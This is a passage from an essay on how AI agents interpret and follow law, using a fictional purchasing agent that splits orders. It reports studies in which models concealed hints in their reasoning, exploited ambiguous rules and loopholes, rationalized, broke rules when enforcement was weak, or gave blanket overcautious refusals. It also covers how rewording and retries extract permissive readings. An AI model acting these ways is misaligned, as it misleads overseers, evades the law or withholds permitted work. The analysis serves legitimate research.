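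An appeal court also reads the case again, and a different panel might disagree with its reading. But the losing party has told the judges what it thinks the trial judge got wrong, the other side has replied, and the judges usually explain whether they agree. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final", and the legal system likewise gives the appeal judges' answer priority whether or not they are wiser than the trial judge.

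Under precedent, trial judges must follow a higher court's published reading of a statute in later cases, even if they disagree with it. An agent does not follow earlier rulings by default. If an auditor rules in Birch's favor, a human purchasing officer will probably remember, but the ruling does not affect the agent unless someone retrains the model or puts the ruling where the agent will read it. Otherwise the next firm with the same facts still has a 30% chance of refusal and, if refused, has to win the same argument again.

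Kolt and colleagues mention research on using repositories of past decisions, a rough counterpart to precedent, to guide AI systems. Even an imperfect repository could help a lot. If the agent found and followed the auditor's ruling in nine out of ten similar cases, and otherwise behaved as before, the chance of refusal would fall from 30% to 3%. But the agent would have to interpret the ruling as well as the rule, such as by deciding whether a ruling about a freezer and its monitoring unit also covers a centrifuge and its spare rotor.

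Courts do not always fit this description. Federal appeal courts label most of their opinions non-precedential, and trial judges often rule without written reasons. In their account of the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues add that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A human purchasing officer would also rarely write down reasons for a $12,000 order, but a manager can question the officer about it and is unlikely to have to make the same correction every week.

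### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike the officer, an AI agent can easily write reasons for every order. Many current models write out steps of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and any language model can write an explanation afterwards. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and another hid the answer in the data attached to the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases,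 and R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. These contradictory arguments resemble the two competent paragraphs in Alder's and Birch's files.

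The evaluation group METR reached a more favorable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When it used hints too complicated for a model to exploit without working something out, the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used them. A chain of thought thus seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Applying a purchasing rule to a long file probably requires written reasoning, but the details that make a reading unstable, such as the layout of a form or the order of two emails, can influence a model without it. An agent could faithfully record how it applied the rule to the facts and still omit the detail that decided the outcome.

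Asking the agent directly is not a reliable remedy. In a 2026 extension of Chen and colleagues' experiment, William Walden asked models to report unusual content in the prompt, and they denied relying on hints that had demonstrably affected their answers. Written reasoning seems better for detecting disobedience. In Okamoto, Erol and Erol's purchasing experiment, models that broke a rule nearly always mentioned it in their reasoning. None of these experiments involved interpreting a disputed law, and the 2025 ones used models that developers have since replaced.

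A judge's opinion may also be a rationalization, and nobody can inspect the judge's brain to find out. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it is committed to deciding other cases under it in the same way. That commitment holds even if the reason is not a true report of what moved the judge. If a court says "these are one purchase because the buyer knew of both needs," the next litigant can hold it to that reason. An unstable agent may abandon its reason on the next run. This seems a deeper defect than unfaithfulness, but it is easier to repair, because an official could adopt the agent's written reasoning as the agency's position and apply it to every supplier.

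A reviewer can also repeat an agent's decision with one detail changed, which is impossible with a judge. If the agent refuses Birch's orders in 90 runs out of 100 with the emails in their original order, and in 20 out of 100 with the emails reversed, Birch has strong evidence that something irrelevant decided its case. Reruns are therefore useful evidence in an appeal, although they cannot replace one. The agency would have to keep the exact files, instructions and model version, and it may not control the version if it rents the model from a developer.

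Some researchers would build the reasons into the agent's reading from the start. O'Keefe and colleagues describe "argument graphs", which represent a legal argument symbolically as linked steps, so that a challenger can attack one step at a time. Researchers have made such graphs for American trade secret law and for the ownership of wild animals. If the graph computes the conclusion, the steps a challenger sees are the ones that produced it. A language model might still have to decide which facts to feed into the graph, though, and that choice could be as unstable as a reading made without one.

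### Rights to explanation and review

Existing law gives some people a right to contest automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

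The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related right of access in 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An agent's own account would meet that standard only if it accurately described how the agent reached its decision.

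Article 22 protects individuals, so Birch, a company, could not use it even if the agency were European. It would cover a person whose benefit claim an agent rejected on its own, even if nobody announced the rejection. The article would be harder to apply if the agent left the claim unprocessed, because it applies to a "decision". It does not apply if an official makes the decision after genuinely considering the agent's advice.

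Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions made using the output of a "high-risk" AI system, including those in which a human takes part. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing benefit claims and selecting job applicants, but not ordinary public purchasing. Article 86 provides only an explanation and does not give anyone the power to change the decision.

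Article 86 is formally in force, but until December 2, 2027, there is arguably no high-risk system for it to cover, because the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk will not apply until then. The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable in July, does not name Article 86 among the provisions it postpones. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable. The postponement also affects the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, and someone who doesn't know about the system is unlikely to ask for an explanation. The wait may be longer for systems already in use by December 2027, because the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even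 if their design doesn't change.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges the action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If the agency ran its AI agent again after a complaint to generate an explanation, the court could not uphold the action on that basis. If the agent had left no reasons, the court would normally send the decision back to the agency.

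Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations, but *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limits this to readings that are the agency's official position and reflect its considered judgment. A reading produced by one run of an unstable AI agent would probably not qualify.

If the fictitious agency were a state body, state law would govern the dispute, and many states have similar rules. For a federal purchase, Birch could file a bid protest, and the Court of Federal Claims would apply the same standard of review. A firm with a sufficient stake may be able to challenge an action the agency never announced, such as placing Alder's two orders, if it learns of the action in time. Silent refusals are harder to challenge. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency to act only if it has failed to take a specific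 step that the law requires. That rule would help a claimant whose application the agency is legally required to decide, but probably not a supplier whose unsolicited quote the agent ignored.

### Suing the principal afterwards

A defender of law-following AI could reply that anyone harmed by an illegal act can sue the principal, and that the court can decide without the agent's reasons whether two orders were really one purchase. This is a good reply when a private principal has clearly broken the law and the loss is large. It is weaker for Birch, whose profit on a $12,000 sale would not pay for a lawsuit, and weaker still for firms that never learned of Alder's orders.

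O'Keefe and colleagues argue that lawsuits are a particularly weak check on governments. Their example of the prison warden illustrates that the victim of an AI agent may have nobody to sue. Suing human officials is difficult too. The Supreme Court has sharply restricted suits for damages against federal officers who violate the Constitution, and for most other wrongs committed on the job, a statute substitutes the United States as the defendant. State and local officials often have qualified immunity, which generally protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. If they lose, their employer usually pays. Qualified immunity especially hinders victims of an agent whose interpretation is unstable, because a right is unlikely to be clearly established when the law is open to two readings.

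O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether liability would give private principals adequate incentives. Some doubted it because insurers will bear much of the cost and cyber insurance seems not to have made companies more secure. Few disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

The law-following design that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would prevent many wrongs that nobody could remedy later, but it would also prevent some disputes from reaching a court. Someone can sue over an illegal action an agent takes, but if an agency's agent wrongly refuses a lawful purchase, the agency has usually broken no law by declining to buy, so the supplier has no case. An overly strict reading could then last for years without a judge seeing it. The agency would have to provide its own reviewer for refusals.

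## Whether an unstable interpreter can find permission for almost anything

A reviewer who relies on complaints will hear about refusals but not about wrongful approvals, because a department that gets what it asked for has no reason to complain. This is worrying if the agent's readings of the law vary, because an agent built to finish its tasks could settle on whichever reading lets it finish. The law would then stop it only when no reading allowed the task. The strongest form of this objection is that such an agent can find permission for almost anything.

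An agent could reach a permissive reading of the law by asking the same question repeatedly until the answer is yes. Its principal could also reword the request until the agent agrees. Even in a single attempt, the agent could reason toward the conclusion its goal requires.

### How variation becomes a bias

Variation in interpretation does not by itself favor permission. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a pair of related orders as one purchase 95% of the time and as two purchases 5% of the time. If it considers the question once and acts on the answer, it places the orders separately 5% of the time. That is unfair to whoever gets the unusual answer, but the agent still refuses to split the orders in nearly every case.

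The bias appears when someone repeats the question until the agent gives a permissive reading, then discards the other answers. If a permissive reading has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50, even though the agent is no more likely to permit the orders on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

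This can happen without anyone intending it, because programmers routinely make software retry a step that fails, and a refusal can look like a failed step. An agency would get the same effect if it sent each order to several agents and accepted the first approval.

The formula exaggerates the danger when repeated attempts tend to give the same answer. If the permissive reading appears half the time in a tenth of doubtful cases and never in the rest, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts find permission in only about 10% of cases. If the agent always repeats its first answer, the figure stays at 5% however often anyone asks. Claude Sonnet 5 almost always repeated its answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so repeating a request to a current model will often gain little.

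Searching also fails if the interpreter never produces the permissive reading. This is hopefully the case for plain crimes, so that no number of attempts would produce a reading on which the prison warden may forge a doctor's note. But if such a reading appears even once in a thousand attempts, 20 attempts find it 2% of the time and 1,000 attempts find it 63% of the time. Ordinary testing can miss a reading this rare. The regulator's 300 clean tests are still consistent with a rate of about 1%, at which 50 attempts succeed 39% of the time.

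The agency can keep simple repetition from raising the 5% chance by making the first refusal final unless the law changes, a relevant fact changes or a reviewer overrules the agent.

### The strictest of twenty readings

The agency could instead collect 20 readings and let the agent act only if all of them permit the act. A forbidden act that each reading has a 5% chance of permitting would then almost never be allowed. But if the agent reads a lawful order as lawful 90% of the time, all 20 readings would permit it only 12% of the time, so the agency would refuse most of its proper purchases. The rule would also help anyone who gains from a refusal, such as a rival supplier hoping for a tender, because a single reading against the purchase would block it.

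A milder version, which takes the strictest of three readings, refuses fewer lawful orders. It allows the same lawful order 73% of the time and the forbidden act about once in 8,000 cases. An agency might accept this tradeoff for large payments, but hardly for office supplies. Both figures again assume that the readings are independent. If they tend to agree, the agency refuses fewer lawful orders but also gets less protection.

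An agent can also be strict without reading the rules. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether six agents would scrape websites (copy their content automatically) when the sites' rules prohibited it. When told to ignore those rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping and on 98.5% of the sites that did not. The researchers inspected its answers and found blanket refusals, with no reasoning about whether the particular site allowed scraping.

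### A principal who keeps asking

A principal who rewords a refused request is more likely to get permission than one who repeats it, because each refusal can show what to change. If the agent refuses the freezer and its monitoring unit because they are "related equipment", the department can resubmit them as "one freezer" and "one temperature recorder". This changes the chance of approval but no relevant fact. New evidence that the two needs arose separately would be different, because a good interpreter should respond to it. Anyone enforcing a ban on second attempts would therefore have to decide whether a new request contains a new fact or only new wording.

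Arbel and Hoffman cite an article in which Brandon Waldon and colleagues warn that users can easily "gamify" models' judgments about language to reflect their own biases. In the experiments on insurance questions, rephrasing alone often changed a model's answer, which suggests how easily users could do this.

A principal's account of the facts can also sway an agent's legal interpretation. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models as legal advisers, found that they can adopt a client's framing of a dispute or invent support for a theory that favors the client. The models knew some law, but used it to support an account they had not checked. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes a related risk, that a model assigned a role such as defense attorney by a user may select or omit legally relevant facts to suit that side. This is proper for an attorney, whose opponent will supply the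 missing facts, but a purchasing agent told to "help the department get its equipment" has no opponent to supply them.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading legal material that looked authoritative. A stronger model might therefore be more likely to accept an official-looking memo in which a department misstates the splitting rule.

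### Lawyers looking for a permission

Human lawyers have long known how to argue from a text to the answer they need. In 1950 the American law professor Karl Llewellyn published 28 pairs of opposed canons, or rules of thumb for interpreting statutes, and showed that courts had used both members of each pair. Under one canon, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under its opposite, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. Another canon requires courts to apply plain language as written, but its opposite makes an exception when the result would be absurd.

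A supplier that wants separate orders can argue that the words "to avoid" seem to require a motive, while a rival can argue that splitting orders defeats the purpose of competitive bidding whatever the motive. An agent that can choose its canon of interpretation after seeing which result it needs would have a respectable argument for either.

Llewellyn thought an advocate had to persuade the court that a reading made good sense of the situation and that the words could support it. No canon could do this alone, so he did not conclude that lawyers can justify anything. Justice Scalia later objected that many of the pairs do not really conflict, since a canon is only one indication of meaning and stronger indications can outweigh it. Both replies depend on a judge who hears the competing arguments and has no stake in the result. An agent with a task to finish is in a worse position, because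 it both makes the arguments and decides between them.

Government lawyers are sometimes in that position. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal advice that the executive branch generally treats as binding. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on detainees, and a federal statute made it a crime to inflict "severe" pain under color of law outside the United States. The office advised that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, a test it had borrowed from statutes on medical benefits. Critics treat the opinion as the standard example of legal advice written to justify a chosen policy. The office withdrew it in 2004 and adopted a broader definition, but said in a footnote that it did not believe its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been different under the new definition.

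Federal law limits how long a president can keep forces in "hostilities" without approval from Congress. In 2011, lawyers in the Obama administration disagreed about whether the bombing of Libya counted. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's chief lawyer thought it did. The White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser thought it did not, and Obama adopted their view. He had the authority to choose, and the reading he chose had serious defenders. Still, a president who can consult four lawyers and follow any of them has more chances to get permission than one who must follow the first.

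Courts often cannot correct such opinions because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge. The practice is slow and embarrassing for people, which partly limits it. Lawyers have to sign their opinions, and some refuse. An AI agent can draft another opinion in seconds and has no professional reputation to lose.

### Good faith and rationalization

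O'Keefe and colleagues write that a law-following agent needs to make a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law. They contrast such an agent with one "merely offering a defense or rationalization", and acknowledge that someone needs a way to tell the two apart. The written analysis often won't reveal the difference, since either agent could write the same paragraph about two purchases.

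The contrast resembles an older one between two attitudes toward law, which O'Keefe and colleagues use to distinguish AI henchmen from law-following agents. Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. Hart replied that many people take an "internal point of view", using rules as standards for judging their own conduct. The bad man wants to know whether the auditor will accept his account of the two orders, while someone with the internal point of view wants to know whether the orders are in fact one purchase. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers can make an agent act as if it took the internal point of view, whatever mental states it has or lacks.

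They warn that an agent might weigh the legal materials carefully and in good faith and still reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order.

A practical way to test good faith is to reverse the incentive. An experimenter can give the agent the same file twice, saying once that the department hopes for separate orders and once that it hopes for a tender. If, consistently across many files, the agent finds two purchases when the department hopes for separate orders and one when it hopes for a tender, the department's wishes are determining the agent's reading. The experimenter does not need to know which reading is correct or trust the agent's explanation.

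### What models do with an ambiguous rule

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports a test of this kind, using rules of the form "A and B or C", which a reader can group in two ways. Suppose a certain tax rate applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". An unmarried donor in New York pays that rate if the donation is enough by itself, but not if living in Texas is always required. The experimenters swapped the rates so that each grouping was sometimes the cheaper one, and gave the models the goal of paying as little as possible.

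The stronger models tended to choose whichever grouping suited the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In a card-game version, Claude first concluded that its card earned 10 points. It then noted that it was supposed to get the maximum, looked for another valid interpretation, and claimed 90. A ban on retries would not have prevented this, because Claude chose among readings within a single attempt.

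In the tax results, the models may not have been defeating the rule's purpose as they understood it, because they often predicted that the government would prefer them to pay less, sometimes citing the theory that high tax rates reduce revenue. But in the card game they correctly predicted that the opponent wanted them to score less, and the three commercial models ranked in the same order as in the tax results.

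Two findings count against the claim that an agent can find permission for almost anything. No model exploited the ambiguity consistently, and even Claude fell far short of getting the better result every time. When the rule was unambiguous and conflicted with the goal, the three commercial models followed it at least 93% of the time in the game and more than 98% of the time in the tax cases. But all of these models are now old, and a short rule with one built-in ambiguity gives an agent far fewer chances to find a favorable reading than a purchasing manual does.

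Language models also sometimes accept tax schemes that would fail. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) altered a step in each of 36 known schemes for reducing tax so that the scheme would definitely fail. They then asked models whether the altered schemes were legally "viable", a low standard roughly like the "reasonable basis" that can protect an American taxpayer from penalties. A tax expert would have found none of them viable, but Claude 4 rated 20 as viable, Gemini 2.5 rated 14 and OpenAI's o3 rated 12.

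When asked whether the schemes were "correct", these three models approved none of them. This result is little evidence of their reliability, because the researchers had revised the altered steps until the models stopped making the mistake. Before the revisions, the models kept making unwarranted factual assumptions that allowed the schemes to work. An agent can therefore find permission without misreading the law. For example, it can read the rule against splitting correctly but assume, because the file has no information on the timing, that the department learned of its second need only after placing the first order.

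An agent that checks whether an action has an arguable legal basis will act more often than one that checks whether the action is lawful. An agent's instructions should distinguish these two questions, as lawyers do.

### Reasoning that training has bent

Training can also select for permissive readings before anyone uses the agent. A developer who rewards completed tasks will more often reward runs in which the agent read the rules permissively, because it went ahead with the task in those runs. The agent may then learn to read rules permissively even if nobody intended to teach it that.

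In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model toward a particular result, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing the riskier of two options, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly misinterpreted them or played them down. In one case it reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society by angering people and so raising awareness of racism.

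Models trained to take risks found reasons to take them when the principles called for caution, and models trained to be cautious found reasons for caution when the principles called for risk. Howe and Carroll deliberately set the training against the principles and used a model much weaker than current agents. Their result therefore shows that a trained goal can override the text in a model's reasoning, but not how often this happens in commercial systems. Conflicts between goals and rules are common, though, because nearly every agent is trained to complete tasks and legal rules often stand in the way.

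### Rules that agents drop openly

An agent that ignores the law does not need a permissive reading of it. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, models often broke the rule about certified vendors after learning that enforcement was weak. With a neutrally worded version of the rule, compliance fell from 60% to 8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 93% to 40% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when the fine was small and an audit was unlikely. When an employee also cited an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%.

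None of these details affects what the regulation requires. The models nearly always mentioned the rule and then recommended a cheaper vendor anyway, as Holmes's bad man would. The experiment is therefore evidence of disobedience, and does not show that an agent can find permission by interpreting the rule. The result closest to interpretation is that Grok and DeepSeek's model complied much less when the rule's verb changed from "expects" to "recommends". But a lawyer would also treat a recommendation as optional, so the models were responding to a legally relevant difference.

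The experiment does show how strongly the goal of saving money or time can push an agent toward breaking a rule. A developer building a law-following agent would have to remove the open defiance. If the developer did this by penalizing only violations that the agent acknowledged, the agent might pursue the same goal by interpreting the regulation narrowly, for example by concluding that it did not cover toner cartridges. Howe and Carroll's results make that a reasonable fear, although nobody seems to have tested it on purchasing agents.

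An AI agent that scrapes a website against the site's rules may have disregarded those rules or misread them. Imperial and colleagues gave six agents a plain request to scrape pages on 1,626 sites that prohibited it, and five of the agents went ahead on nearly all of the sites. The researchers then examined 1,260 violations, including some in which the user had told the agent to comply with the site's rules. The agent gave a reason in 535 of them. In about 70% of those 535, it relied on the site's robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as allowing scraping. In less than 1%, it said the terms did not bind it.

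Imperial and colleagues suggest that failures of interpretation explain the violations better than wholesale rejection of the rules. That is plausible for the violations with reasons, but more than half had none. Misreading the terms accounts for about 8% of all 1,260 violations, and relying on the robots.txt file accounts for about 30%. On 1,024 of the prohibited sites, the terms forbade scraping but the file did not, so an agent that stopped at the file found permission there without looking for the prohibition in the terms.

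The mistakes also tended to favor scraping. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to comply with the sites' rules but not shown them, it scraped about 60% of the sites that prohibited scraping and refused on 16% of those that did not. The errors of people who received a plain request were more balanced, as they scraped 51% of the prohibited sites and refused on 39% of the others. Claude favored scraping considerably less when the prompt included the full text of the rules, scraping 16% of the prohibited sites and refusing on 8% of the others. Much of the permission that agents find may therefore come from not having read the rules, which is easier to fix than a habit of distorting them.

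### "Maximum profit legally"

Even a perfectly stable and accurate reader of a law could defeat its purpose. Kolt quotes a scenario from the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system all the world's financial information, laws and regulations, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects the system to find many new ways of exploiting the rules, including some that humans could not understand and so would not notice. Kolt uses the scenario to argue against relying on sanctions to control agents, since an agent that stays within the words of the law has done nothing punishable.

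An unstable interpreter starts with an action and looks for a reading that permits it, whereas Schneier's system starts with a reading and looks for an action it permits. Even if the purchasing agent always treated the freezer and its monitoring unit as one purchase, it might still propose buying the freezer and leasing the monitoring unit if the rule covered only purchases. Making its reading stable would not prevent this and might even make the loophole easier to exploit, because a loophole is more useful when the reading it depends on won't change.

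In a small real example reported by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview devised an apparently new tax scheme in which a taxpayer and others share a trust fund that makes two opposite bets. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer holds the largest share, so most of the loss reduces the taxpayer's tax bill. The others then put in more money, and most of the later gain goes to them. A tax expert judged that the scheme worked under the existing rules. The model's proposals fully worked for only 11 of the 36 problems, but someone looking for a loophole needs only one that works. The researchers hope tax authorities will use such models to find and close loopholes first.

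One response is to have agents follow the purpose of the law as well as its words. Kolt thinks an agent with Hart's internal point of view might do so, but considers it an open question whether anyone can build one. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent following the letter of the law will find the nearest workaround that technically complies, but that one following its spirit must judge what the law is for. That judgment brings back the disputes about values that law-following AI was meant to avoid.

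The dilemma is real, but its second half is overstated, because the purpose of a bidding rule is much narrower than morality in general, and officials can write it down. A more important drawback here is that an agent can find permissions as well as prohibitions in a rule's purpose. If bidding exists to save public money, an agent might reason that a tender for the freezer would cost more in staff time than it could save, and so place the orders separately on the ground that this serves the rule's purpose.

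### How much an agent could justify

The claim that an unstable interpreter can find permission for nearly any action is true only if a permissive reading appears, at least occasionally, for nearly every action. No experiment shows this. Most of what a purchasing agent does is lawful on any reading, and models usually follow a clear rule they are given, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The claim is much stronger when it is unclear how a rule applies. A permissive reading is often available in such cases, and an agent or principal who can search for one has a good chance of finding it.

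Clear rules reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. An agent can still get around a clear rule by assuming a convenient fact, or by reading no further once it finds a document that allows the task. The opinion on interrogation shows that able lawyers can produce a permissive reading of a statute against torture when their client wants one. A model that can write a competent legal argument can presumably do the same, but developers would have to test it with repeated and reworded requests to learn whether it would do so for a serious crime, and how often.

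A stable agent can also be too permissive. Suppose an agent always treats two orders as separate unless someone has written down a plan to avoid bidding. Suppliers can predict its decisions, and Alder and Birch get the same answer. But departments would soon learn not to put such plans in writing, and the rule against splitting orders would stop almost nothing. An unstable agent that approved 70% of doubtful pairs would at least send the other 30% to tender.

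An auditor could find and correct the lax agent's mistake more easily, but its greater consistency does harm until then. A developer who trains an agent to complete purchases and then removes the variation in its answers could make the permissive reading permanent.

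## Whose reading of the law should bind the agent

Someone must decide what an agent's answers should be before making them consistent. An interpretive standard is a rule that sets whose reading, or which method of reading, an agent must act on. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss using either the agent's own judgment or a prediction of what a court would decide. A designer could also have the agent follow an official interpretation, apply one method to every rule, or stop and ask a person. For a firm like Birch, these standards differ in how well the firm can foresee the answer, whether it can challenge the answer, and how often no answer is available.

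### The agent's own judgment

An agent with no other instruction acts on the reading it finds most convincing, much as a conscientious purchasing officer does. This approach has the advantage of working on questions that no court or official has considered.

Hardly anyone outside the agency can predict the result, though. Birch could ask the same commercial model its question, but Birch would not have the agency's instructions or the department's emails, and a difference in wording alone might change the answer. The result is also awkward to challenge, because if the standard is the agent's own judgment, the agent meets it by acting on that judgment, even if Birch can argue that it misread the rule.

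O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is hard to discover from law that is indeterminate. More research may help an agent discover the law, but it will not settle a question the law leaves open. A default for doubtful cases, such as preferring a tender, would help Birch only if the agent always recognized the same pairs of orders as doubtful.

### A prediction of what a court would decide

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes described a legal duty as nothing but a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. Philosophers call this the prediction theory of law. O'Keefe and colleagues find a standard based on it more appealing than the agent's own judgment, because it ties the agent to human institutions whose job is to settle disputed law. The standard also lets outsiders check the agent's forecast. Birch's lawyer can read the same published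 decisions, make her own forecast, and point to a case the agent overlooked.

The theory has a well-known defect as an account of what law is. Hart and others pointed out that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to forecast her own ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that someone who is unsure of the law can reasonably act on a prediction even if the theory is false. That seems right for a purchasing agent, which has to act before any judge has considered the matter.

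When the agent predicts a judgment, however, O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid it to consider that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to grant a pardon. Any of these might change the outcome, but none would make the act lawful. They find a precedent for such limits in the federal courts, which sometimes have to apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. A federal judge then makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. She may study that court's past decisions, but she may not base her guess on the knowledge that its swing justice takes bribes.

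For small purchases, the agent must also ignore the likelihood that nobody will sue. A dispute over $12,000 rarely reaches a court, so an agent that forecast actual judgments would conclude that it could safely split almost any order. The agent has to predict what a court would decide if it heard the case with all the facts. The designer must also specify which court, since a trial judge might approve the two orders and an appeal court might reverse that decision.

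The standard is least useful for executive-branch rules that courts rarely or never apply. When ten members of Congress sued over the bombing of Libya in 2011, for instance, a federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether Obama had broken the law. An agent could still imagine how a court would rule if it heard such a case, but with few earlier rulings to go on, its prediction would mostly reflect its own judgment.

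### Acting only when 95% sure

A prediction has a probability, so the designer must decide how sure the agent has to be. Suppose the agency tells its agent to place related orders separately only if a court is at least 95% likely to approve. This works well in clear cases. The agent might put the chance of approval at 2% for the copier billed in two halves and at 99.9% for the desk and the unrelated heater, and small changes in those estimates would not affect its decision.

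For the freezer and its monitoring unit, suppose that the estimate varies between 90% and 97%, depending on details like the order of the emails. If every value in that range is equally likely, the estimate reaches the 95% threshold in 29% of runs, and the agent places the orders separately. It refuses in the other 71%, so two runs have a 41% chance of making opposite decisions. The agent considers the orders very probably lawful on every run, but the threshold turns a difference of a few percentage points into opposite decisions.

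An agent that acted whenever approval was more likely than not would have placed these orders every time. But a 50% threshold would cause the same problem when estimates vary around 50%. Averaging helps more, because the average of 25 independent estimates for the freezer would almost always be close to 93.5%, so the agent would almost always refuse. Averaging would not help if the estimates centered on 95%, or if all 25 came from the same arrangement of the file and that arrangement raised them.

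The threshold also reflects a judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an act is lawful, H the harm if the agent does it and it is unlawful, and B the harm if the agent refuses and it is lawful. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and refusing has an expected harm of pB, so acting is better when p is greater than H/(H + B). A threshold of 95% therefore makes sense only if an unlawful act is 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Just below the threshold, the agent will block about 19 lawful acts for every unlawful one it prevents.

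A threshold of nineteen is far too low for forging a prisoner's medical record and probably too high for buying office equipment. If the agent wrongly refuses to split the freezer order, the department waits some weeks for a tender. If it wrongly splits the order, the public loses the benefit of competition on $12,000 of equipment. Using one threshold for every law would be a mistake, and even a sensible set of thresholds would leave some cases close to the line.

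### The cost of refusing lawful acts

In other settings, a mistaken refusal can be as serious as a violation. One example is autonomous weapons, which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. A weapon with too permissive a reading of the law of war will kill civilians, but one with too strict a reading may refuse to engage a lawful target and leave the soldiers who rely on it exposed.

Strictness can also change what a law does in practice. Legislators often write rules expecting only partial enforcement. The workshop participants discussed research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Rules that now have little effect could become more restrictive than the legislators intended. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. They add that the law sometimes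 excuses a violation, as with the defense of necessity, so an agent that considered only the prohibition would misread the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal systems probably also need some disobedience to develop. They regard the risk of slowing governments' adoption of AI as perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. These concerns are a reason not to give agents a general instruction to refuse whenever they are in doubt, but they matter less where refusing only means putting an order out to tender.

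### An official interpretation

An agency can remove much of the guesswork by publishing its interpretation. Its legal office might rule that equipment a department expects to use together counts as one purchase, even if the orders have different dates. Birch could read the ruling before preparing a quote. A firm that thought the ruling was wrong could challenge it directly, and a successful challenge would change every later decision. Tax authorities already do this. A taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the US Internal Revenue Service, which will explain how it would apply the law, and the taxpayer can generally rely on the answer.

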